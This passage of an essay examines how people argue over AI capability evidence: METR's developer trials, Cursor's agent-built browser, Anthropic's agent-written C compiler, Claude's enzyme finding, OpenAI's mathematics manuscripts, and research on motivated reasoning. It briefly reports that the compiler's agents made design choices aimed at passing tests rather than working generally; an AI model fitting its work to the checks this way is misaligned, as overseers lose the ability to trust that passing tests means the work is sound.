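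Neither objection addresses the finding that METR considered firmer, that the developers misjudged how AI affected their own work. A programmer who rejects the trial because AI obviously saves time is relying on the kind of impression that proved wrong in the trial. Almost all of the developers (93%) had used language models before, and those who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, which counts against another popular explanation, that the developers were inexperienced with AI. Willison published a reply from Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, who objected to readers using a single factor to explain away the whole slowdown.

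Recht's more technical criticism was that METR's statistical model assumed that work on one task did not affect the next. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so tiredness or practice from one task could affect another. Becker and colleagues had listed task order among the factors whose effect was unclear. Recht would have preferred simple averages for the two groups of tasks, which show a larger slowdown of 34%. METR's model reduced it to 19% because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

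Some readers didn't take the expected side. Goedecke was surprised by the slowdown but praised the study. *No Satisfaction* (2025), which calls AI coding tools "spicy autocomplete", avoids gloating and points readers to criticisms of METR's methods.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, where they also announced that they no longer trusted the method. They had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

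| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group was clearly faster with AI. The evidence for a change between the trials is a little stronger. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the shift from +19% to −18% is just over two standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the second figure covers only ten of the original 16 developers, and by then developers were much choosier about their tasks.

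This choosiness was the main problem. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

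Suppose a developer has eight small tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and two big tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks by about two-thirds, but if the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR thought the real bias was more limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be affected. Still, it concluded that the trial had probably understated the benefit of AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This fits METR's conclusion, because those were the kind of tasks that people were holding back.

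METR had made things worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR thought higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut. Another problem was that some developers started an AI agent on one task and did something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Some also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

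The first trial had this problem too. Becker and colleagues had warned in 2025 that heavy users of AI might be less likely to join, and the developer who wrote about the trial's short shelf life had also held back important tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. But a trial that assigns AI use by coin flip works best when people don't much mind working without it. As AI improved, the people and tasks with the most to gain from it were the first to drop out, so METR would have learned less from the second trial even if it had run it exactly like the first.

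METR said AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only "very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. On 4 April 2026, the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts had used the figure for ten returning developers and left out the 47 new ones, the uncertainty interval and METR's warning. Nine days later, another blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), said the update confirmed that developers were "Still 19% Slower With AI".

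Many people never saw the update. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says that the first trial had been "all over the place" but that the writer came across the second only months after METR published it.

### What METR tried next

METR next tried a survey, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people can use AI to quickly do tasks that were not worth doing before.

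After the 2025 trial, METR doubted such answers, with good reason. It inspected public work from two of the people who reported the largest gains in value and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. METR suspected that they had the 2025 result in mind, but could not be sure whether this had made their answers more accurate or just lower.

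METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with around 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

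Testing the models directly has its own difficulties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

METR returned to random assignment that same month, with a pilot that gave everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and nobody had to work without it. But the pilot compares two AI models on a single task, so it cannot show how much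 faster either model makes people than working without AI, which was the question in 2025.

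## Do results that favour AI go through the same cycle?

Apple's puzzles and METR's first trial made AI look weaker than many people expected, and enthusiasts looked for flaws in them. When a result makes AI look strong, sceptics look for the flaws, and in 2026 they usually found some within a week. Many of these flaws were real, but they often concerned claims the experimenters had not been trying to support.

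### A browser built by a swarm

Cursor makes the code editor that most of METR's developers used. In January 2026 one of its engineers, Wilson Lin, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how hundreds of AI agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned and handed out tasks, others wrote the code, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Most of the post is about coordination. For example, when all agents had equal status, they avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin showed pages on a screen and said that building a browser is extremely difficult, but did not say how well this one worked.

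Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the browser first in a post on X, quoted in the hostile column *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*: "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." He said that the browser "kind of works" and that its rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, was built from scratch. The post had over six million views, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, whose headline added "with no human help".

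Two days after Lin's post, a programmer tried to run the browser and could not. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors when compiling it (turning the source code into a program that runs). None of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. Cursor had supplied no build instructions and had not marked any version as working. The programmer conceded that Cursor never said the browser worked, but objected that a screenshot and talk of "meaningful progress" implied that it did.

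Cursor soon added instructions. Simon Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, as he describes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct. There were glitches, such as a huge plus sign near the search button, and he took them as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. He had recently predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and this was roughly the quality he had in mind.

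Lin said in an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that he had never meant anyone to use the browser. He wanted to study how a large group of agents behaves, and a browser is a huge, well-specified project for them to work on. About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Requiring every saved version to compile would have made the agents spend much of their time waiting for one another, so Lin tolerated small errors that other agents fixed a few versions later.

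That explanation weakens one part of the rebuttal. At the peak, the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions could cover only a few minutes of work. Nobody can conclude from searching them that the browser never ran. But anyone who downloaded the browser that week got something broken, which is a serious fault in a product, though a minor one in a study of coordination.

The phrase "from scratch" is less accurate. The agents copied in an existing library for laying out parts of a page, and borrowed a JavaScript engine while other agents were still writing one. Lin accepted that they should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, and said he had never told them how much they could borrow. At the time of the interview, JavaScript, which many websites need, was off because the agents had decided to disable it.

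Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a basic rival browser with a single agent in three days. It took 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The two browsers do not have the same features, so the line counts are a poor measure of efficiency. But Lin had asked whether adding agents gets more done, and this browser provides the single-agent comparison his experiment lacked. The result made AI look more capable and the swarm less necessary, so it did not fully support either side of the original argument.

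### A compiler for $20,000

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a similar project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can carry out, and much of the world's basic software is written in C. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor and compile the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

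Carlini listed the defects himself. On ordinary PC processors, the compiler relied on GCC, an established free compiler, to compile the code for one stage of Linux's startup. Its own versions of the tools that turn compiled code into a runnable program were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off.

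He also reported that most of his effort went into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course. When they tried to compile Linux, all sixteen kept fixing the same bug and overwriting one another's work. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug.

Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler*, whose full headline ends "With Zero Human Input", left out most of this. The article stressed that the compiler "wasn't tested on simple 'Hello World' programs". On some recent Linux systems, Claude's compiler could not compile "Hello World", which only prints a greeting and is traditionally the first program a beginner writes.

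In *Fix #1*, a proposed repair, figitaki (2026) traced the failure to a small cause: a fixed list of folders where the compiler looked for some standard files. The list covered versions 10 to 14 of GCC, but the newest systems came with version 15 or 16. Commenters mocked the agents for writing such a list, and some reported systems where the repair would not work either.

A compiler that can handle Linux can handle a program that prints a greeting, so the bug is weak evidence against its ability to translate C. It is stronger evidence that the agents had fitted the compiler to the machines and tests they were working with. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, came to a similar view after reading the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the compiler a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He found several design choices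 aimed at passing tests, doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them, and saw "nothing novel" in it.

Carlini and Lattner also differed over where the design came from. Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. In software, that phrase usually means the programmers have not seen the code they are replacing. Lattner wrote that GCC and LLVM were clearly in Claude's training data and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into another programming language. He did not fault Claude for this, since he had learned from GCC himself, but his point counts against the idea that cutting off the internet made the work independent.

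*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that people quarrelled over both projects because neither had made clear what it was measuring. Both projects gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the software they produce is fit to use. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would write. The essay version adds that many of the complaints were really about qualities that are hard to specify, such as reliability and ease of maintenance.

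The diagnosis fits the browser better than the compiler. Carlini called his project a "capability benchmark" and said he wanted to find out what models can only just achieve. But he had also asked the agents for an optimising compiler compatible with GCC, so readers who judged it as a compiler were using a standard he had set. Unlike Lin, he had given the same project to earlier models, so readers can see progress whichever standard they prefer. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

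### A pattern in viral DNA

Anyone could download the browser and the compiler and try them, but the next dispute depended on evidence that outsiders could not see. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with repeated DNA sequences similar to those of CRISPR. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeated sequence in DNA.

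About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). People did all the laboratory work, according to the announcement as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic said openly that nobody yet knew what the system does. Headlines emphasised different aspects of the result. Constantin (2026) used *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, while Kanchwala's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, added that the system "could rewrite the future of gene editing".

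Biologists first objected to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, which pointed out that the agents had found a pattern around a known enzyme. In a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, one biologist wrote that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR gives some support to both sides. Researchers described the repeats in 1987 but did not show by experiment that they are part of an immune system until 2007. The first observation mattered, but nobody could have known how much at the time.

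The second objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen. He said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had discussed its unpublished results with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Katie Hunt, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, but Mestre still stopped using Claude.

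Anthropic's statement that nobody had catalogued the pattern can be true even if Mestre's team found it first, because the team had not published. The result's value as evidence of Claude's ability depends on how the agents found the pattern. If they found it independently, the Copenhagen work makes the result more impressive, because specialists had thought the same system worth years of study. If the team's results somehow reached the agents, or if Anthropic's scientists pointed the agents towards this enzyme, the result is much weaker evidence. Full records of the instructions and the agents' work could show how closely people guided the search, but only Anthropic can fully check what went into the training data.

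### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics has had the same kind of dispute over novelty, and it ended much faster. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom tracks their status on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, and other OpenAI staff spread similar claims. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Bloom replied that the announcement was a serious misrepresentation, and Weil deleted his post.

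Finding those papers was useful, because old results can be hard to recognise when they are written in different terms, but it was a different ability from the one announced. The dispute was short because anyone could look up the papers, whereas the prior work on the enzyme was unpublished.

A year later OpenAI had a much stronger case. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. That is about 0.4% of the manuscripts. A reader who wanted to dismiss the release could cite the withdrawal without giving the total.

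About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The author writes the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program at its core checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms, rejecting the proof if any step fails. This catches mistakes such as a sign error inside a proof.

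This settles whether the theorem is true, even for readers who distrust the company, because nobody has to rely on the author's reputation or a referee's patience. The compiler's test suites could not do this, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, while a proof covers every case that falls under the theorem.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the headline claim. Suppose a problem asks for three different whole numbers with some property, and the Lean version leaves out the word "different". Lean would then accept a proof that uses the same number three times, which would be a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician can look for such a gap by reading just the statement and its definitions, which are often a tiny fraction of the Lean code. For the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, readers still have to go through the argument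 itself.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't resolve disputes about novelty or credit. If GPT-5 had written new proofs for those ten Erdős problems, Lean could have accepted all of them even though the problems had already been solved. Lean also doesn't record where an idea came from, so it can't settle how much a proof owes to earlier work or to a person's hints.

It also does not settle what the results imply about general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A sceptic can point to the nine in ten on which it made no progress, and an enthusiast can answer that these were open research problems and that one prompt is very little help. The enthusiast has the stronger argument. But an open problem may be famous and hard, or merely obscure,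 and checking a proof does not show which kind of problem it solved.

The sceptic has a stronger case when asking whether the ability carries over to other work. Lattner noted that AI coding systems do best where success is clear and a computer can verify it. Mathematics with a proof checker meets those conditions about as well as any work can. There is no such check for deciding what a strange enzyme is for, or whether a browser will be easy to maintain in five years, so we can infer little from 372 results in mathematics about whether the ability extends to such tasks.

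### Objections that change sides

Results that favour AI and results that don't both draw the objection that the headline describes something the experiment didn't measure. When the models Apple tested failed to list moves correctly, readers took this to mean that AI cannot reason. Readers also took a week of coordination between Cursor's agents to mean that AI had built a browser without help.

The objection about tools also recurs, in reverse. Lawrence Chan complained that the models in Apple's study couldn't run code, while critics of Claude's compiler complained that it relied on GCC. Both complaints depend on how much of the surrounding software should count as part of the AI. A reader who would let a model solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program has little reason to object when agents use an existing layout library, unless somebody claimed they had worked from scratch. A reader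 who objects to the compiler's use of GCC should likewise see some sense in Apple's ban on tools.

Small samples weaken results both for and against AI. METR's trial had 16 developers, and Carlini reported on one compiler written by Opus 4.6. A single success shows that something is possible, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it is weak evidence of how often the same attempt would work. The evidence is even weaker if a company runs twenty experiments and announces the one that went well.

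Some objections apply only to failures. Enthusiasts could say that METR had tested old tools and that newer ones would do better, but a sceptic cannot use a newer model to dismiss a success. A method that needs fewer resources can still make a success look less remarkable, as the one-agent browser did. The complaint that evaluators gave a model too little time or too poor a prompt also applies only to failures.

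Other objections apply only to successes. When a model fails to get three actors and their agents across a river, nobody disputes who deserves the credit or suspects that a person secretly helped. The suspicion that a model had seen the answer in training also applies to successes, including those within a study unfavourable to AI. Apple's team used it to explain why the models managed so many moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

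Another difference is that a program can confirm that a theorem holds or that a list of moves solves a puzzle, but no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability. Apple's grading program proved that the long lists of moves were wrong, but people then argued for months about why.

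## Why can readers of the same result end up further apart?

Readers who object to a small sample only when they dislike the result may be engaging in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. But they may also have good reason to doubt a result that conflicts with what they already know. Psychologists have studied both possibilities since the 1970s, mostly with political questions. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people rate a study more highly when they agree with its result. The evidence that reading the same studies pushes people further apart is much weaker.

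### The death penalty experiment

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on mixed evidence in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against (recounted in Guess and Coppock 2020, appendix). Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The psychologists varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

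The students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured it 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further towards the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further away.

The students first saw a card with only a study's finding, and both groups reported moving toward that finding. Then they read about the study's method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Critics of the comparison between states, for example, objected that ten other pairs of states might have given the opposite answer. After reading all this, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had left them more in favour of the death penalty. The objections gave them a reason to set aside an unwelcome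 finding. Many people who heard about Apple's puzzle study or METR's trial heard the objections at the same time.

Guess and Coppock ran the experiment again online in 2014, with 118 people, and got the same pattern. But they think Lord, Ross and Lepper misread it. The original students estimated how far their own views had moved. Later researchers instead measured people's views before and after the reading, and none found that the two sides had moved apart. The original experiment also had no comparison group that read something else, so it could not show what effect the mixed evidence had.

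Guess and Coppock added the missing comparison in their main study, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, first released in 2018. They randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read different pairs of studies about the death penalty, such as two for deterrence, two against it, or one of each. People who read two studies for deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more on a seven-point scale than people who read two against, and the difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. They ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three, 23 of the 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes a conclusion.

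These are averages, so they could hide a minority of people who moved the wrong way. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views more extreme, but not often.

People can therefore call a study poor and still learn something from it. Disputes about AI may look more hopeless than they are because the public mostly sees what people say about a study's quality and rarely sees when those people change their minds slightly.

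Experiments like these also give participants no choice about what to read, as people usually have outside the laboratory. In 2009, William Hart and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in which people could choose, and found that the odds of picking information that agreed with one's views were almost twice the odds of picking information that did not. Two people who would both respond sensibly to the same ten studies can still end up further apart if each reads a different five.

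### Scientists do it too

In research published in 1993, Jonathan Koehler tested whether scientific training protects people from judging studies by their results. He gave invented reports to 297 graduate students in the sciences, who thought better of the reports that agreed with what they already believed. He then studied a real dispute, over extrasensory perception, by writing to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the research. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the sceptics (30%) replied.

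Each participant evaluated a made-up telepathy experiment in which a sender looks at a picture and a receiver in another place tries to describe it. The versions differed in whether telepathy seemed to work and in how good the safeguards were, such as whether the judges knew the right answer. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, though the difference might have been due to chance.

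The written comments were mostly negative, and the well-run experiment did not get significantly fewer negative comments than the badly run one. Counting criticisms is therefore a poor way to judge a study. If more people want to object to an AI evaluation, it may attract forty objections in a week and still be no worse than one that attracts four.

Researchers can also be biased towards their own results. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of published papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors' hypotheses. A likely reason is that people look for mistakes when a number disappoints them but not when it pleases them. The same habit would distort AI evaluations. If a model scores low, an evaluator who expected a high score will search for bugs, but one who expected a low score may leave them unfixed.

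People can favor a result because it is positive, as well as because it fits their beliefs. In an experiment for *Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023), people preferred studies that had found an effect, even when they thought the hypothesis was as likely to be false as true. To these undecided people, a positive finding mattered about as much as a large sample. The preference was stronger among people who already believed the hypothesis.

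### Does being good with numbers help?

If people disagreed only because they misunderstood the data, those who were better with numbers should agree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with a deliberately confusing table. In one version it showed what happened to people with a skin rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
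|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. This is easy to miss because the largest number in the table, 223, makes the cream seem to work. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice it.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. Now the answers split along political lines, most widely among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, accepting a first impression that suited their politics and working out the percentages when it didn't.

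The finding has not held up well, which weakens it as an explanation of why experts argue so bitterly about AI. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five later studies that did not find effects of this kind. One is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. Another, by Stagnaro and colleagues in 2023, took account of complaints about the earlier attempts and still did not find the effect. Kahan had made one of those complaints in 2017, when other researchers said they had failed to replicate his result. He objected that their sample differed from his in size and in its range of politics and numerical skill. His objection was a fair criticism of that study, but it is less convincing as an answer to all five.

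A newer study finds that ability helps in one way and not in another. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a quiz about the news, covering immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They measured motivated reasoning as a difference between two probabilities:

motivated reasoning = P(correct answer when the truth suits one's views) − P(correct answer when it does not)

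People who did well on a reasoning test gave more correct answers, both comfortable and uncomfortable, so the gap between the two stayed about the same overall. On the science questions, which included some controversial and conspiratorial claims, the gap was larger among more educated people. The gap was also larger than in earlier research with easier questions, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that hard questions leave more room for motives to affect answers. If they are right, disputes over AI should be especially prone to this, because deciding whether a benchmark measures reasoning is harder than deciding whether a news story is true.

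The participants then took the quiz again with an informative but not always correct hint about each answer. They seldom changed their answers, and they were least willing to change those that suited their views. Overconfident people also learned less from the hints.

Cefala and colleagues see this as a sign that people discount unwelcome information. But their basic model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of how likely a news story is to be true. Someone who has followed the subject for years and believes that inequality is rising will find a report of falling inequality less plausible, and will need a better hint to accept it. Part of the gap may come from such differences in belief rather than from a wish for a particular answer.

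### How readers can draw apart without bias

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a model that has just failed a test, it says:

odds that the model is able, after the failure = odds before × P(failure if able) ÷ P(failure if unable)

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a new model can plan. The model then fails a planning test. On a sound test, a model that can plan would fail 10% of the time, and one that cannot would fail 95%. On a faulty test, such as one with a wrong answer key, any model would fail 95% of the time.

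Ana trusts the people who made the test and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is faulty. Ben has found many wrong answer keys and puts the chance at 60%. They therefore disagree about how often an able model would fail:

Ana: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14

Ben: 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.61

Ana and Ben both expect a model that can't plan to fail the test 95% of the time. After the model fails, Ana's belief that it can plan drops from 50% to 13%, while Ben's drops only to 39%. They agreed before the test and now differ by 26 percentage points, although both followed Bayes' rule. One of them is probably badly wrong about the answer key, but they can find out by checking it.

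Carla and Dev disagree about the model instead. Carla is 90% sure it can plan, while Dev thinks the chance is 10%. They both give the test a 20% chance of being faulty.

| Reader | Model can plan: before | Model can plan: after | Test is faulty: before | Test is faulty: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 39% | 60% | 73% |
| Carla | 90% | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Dev | 10% | 3% | 20% | 22% |

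Before the result, Carla and Dev would have rated the test the same. Afterwards, Carla thinks it is probably faulty, while Dev hardly changes his mind about it. Koehler found a similar split among his scientists, and in Carla and Dev's case it follows from arithmetic alone. Koehler's sceptics may have been right to react more strongly than the parapsychologists, since telepathy would contradict much well-tested science and a mistake in one experiment would not.

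All four readers became less confident in the model. Two readers can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about what the evidence means. Apple's team and Lawrence Chan disagreed in this way about why models' written working was shorter on puzzles near the size at which they failed. Suppose two readers are each 50% confident that a model can reason, and then see it stop early. The first thinks a model that cannot reason is five times as likely to stop early as one that can, so that reader's confidence should fall to 17%. The second thinks a model that can reason is twice as likely to stop early as one that cannot, so that reader's confidence should rise to 67%.

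In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), Benoît and Dubra apply this kind of argument to the death penalty experiment. They argue that even if both sides did become more convinced of their original views, each side might have evaluated the evidence without bias. Guess and Coppock agree that Bayes' rule allows this when people disagree about how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true.

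Bayes' rule still limits how readers can respond to a result. Carla may doubt the test because she trusts the model, but she must still lower her confidence to 72%. If she says the test must be faulty and stays at 90%, she is giving her original opinion more weight than her own numbers justify. Had the model passed, her confidence would have risen to 99%. Before the test, the likely small rise and the less likely large fall balance exactly, so her expected confidence afterward is still 90%. A reader who knows in advance that either result will strengthen their opinion is not following Bayes' rule, whatever their starting beliefs.

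### Telling the two explanations apart

Disagreement alone doesn't show that someone's reasoning is motivated. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents and not people, distinguishes motivated reasoning from a shift towards what someone already believed. The shift describes only which conclusion they reach. Reasoning is motivated when they reach a conclusion by searching for, using or interpreting evidence selectively, so showing it takes evidence beyond the shift itself.

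To get that evidence, a researcher could ask Carla, before she sees the result, how likely the test is to be faulty and how often an able model would fail it. The researcher could then use Bayes' rule to work out how much the result should change her view. If enthusiasts and sceptics both regularly end up closer to their original views than their own numbers justify, they are not simply applying different beliefs. This would not prove a motive, because people may just be bad at the calculation. To test for a motive, the researcher would need to compare the errors people make on welcome and unwelcome results, after allowing for how surprising each result was.

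Another way is to assign the motive at random. A researcher could promise a randomly chosen half of the readers a bonus if a later, independent test finds that the model has the capability, and promise the other half a bonus if it does not. Because the groups are random, any difference in how they judge the first test must come from what they want to be true, not from what they knew beforehand. But a small bonus may matter much less to people than a reputation built over ten years.

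Some people may give a partisan answer to show which side they are on, without quite believing it. Guess and Coppock cite research suggesting that this explains part of the apparent disagreement about political facts. Paying people for correct answers tests for this. If the payment narrows the gap between the two sides, some of the gap came from people showing loyalty rather than saying what they believed.

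No published experiment appears to have used any of these designs on readers of AI capability results. The closest is *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), in which 129 students at a Chinese university rated the logic of two passages on the same subject, one by a chatbot from Baidu and one by a student. The passages were unlabeled, but at least 90% of the students correctly guessed which was the chatbot's. Students who preferred the human passage tended to overlook the clear structure of the chatbot's, while those who preferred the chatbot's passage missed its invented evidence. In a second study, with 233 volunteers, opinions about AI's logical ability were linked to the ratings.

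Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI shaped their ratings, but the design can't establish this. The students gave their opinions of AI after rating the passages, so a good or bad impression of the chatbot's passage could have influenced those opinions. They also rated only one pair of passages. In one of the published tables, the students who preferred the chatbot's passage seem to have a lower average opinion of AI's logic, which is the reverse of the main claim. Randomly labelling the same passage as human or AI would be a better test, though it still wouldn't separate beliefs from wishes.

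*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares how people update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which Cun's study does not do. Its 240 participants estimated how accurate an AI system was and then saw how it performed, over 7,200 trials in total. They changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required, and their experience of one task affected what they expected on an unrelated one. Updating too slowly keeps people who already disagree apart, but it does not push them further apart. The study did not compare enthusiasts and sceptics reading about the same disputed result.

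For now, someone who accuses an opponent in an AI dispute of motivated reasoning is usually guessing. The accusation is more reasonable when the opponent has applied different standards to the same kind of evidence, for instance by rejecting one trial for having only 16 participants and praising another that had ten.

### Who chooses which results people see?

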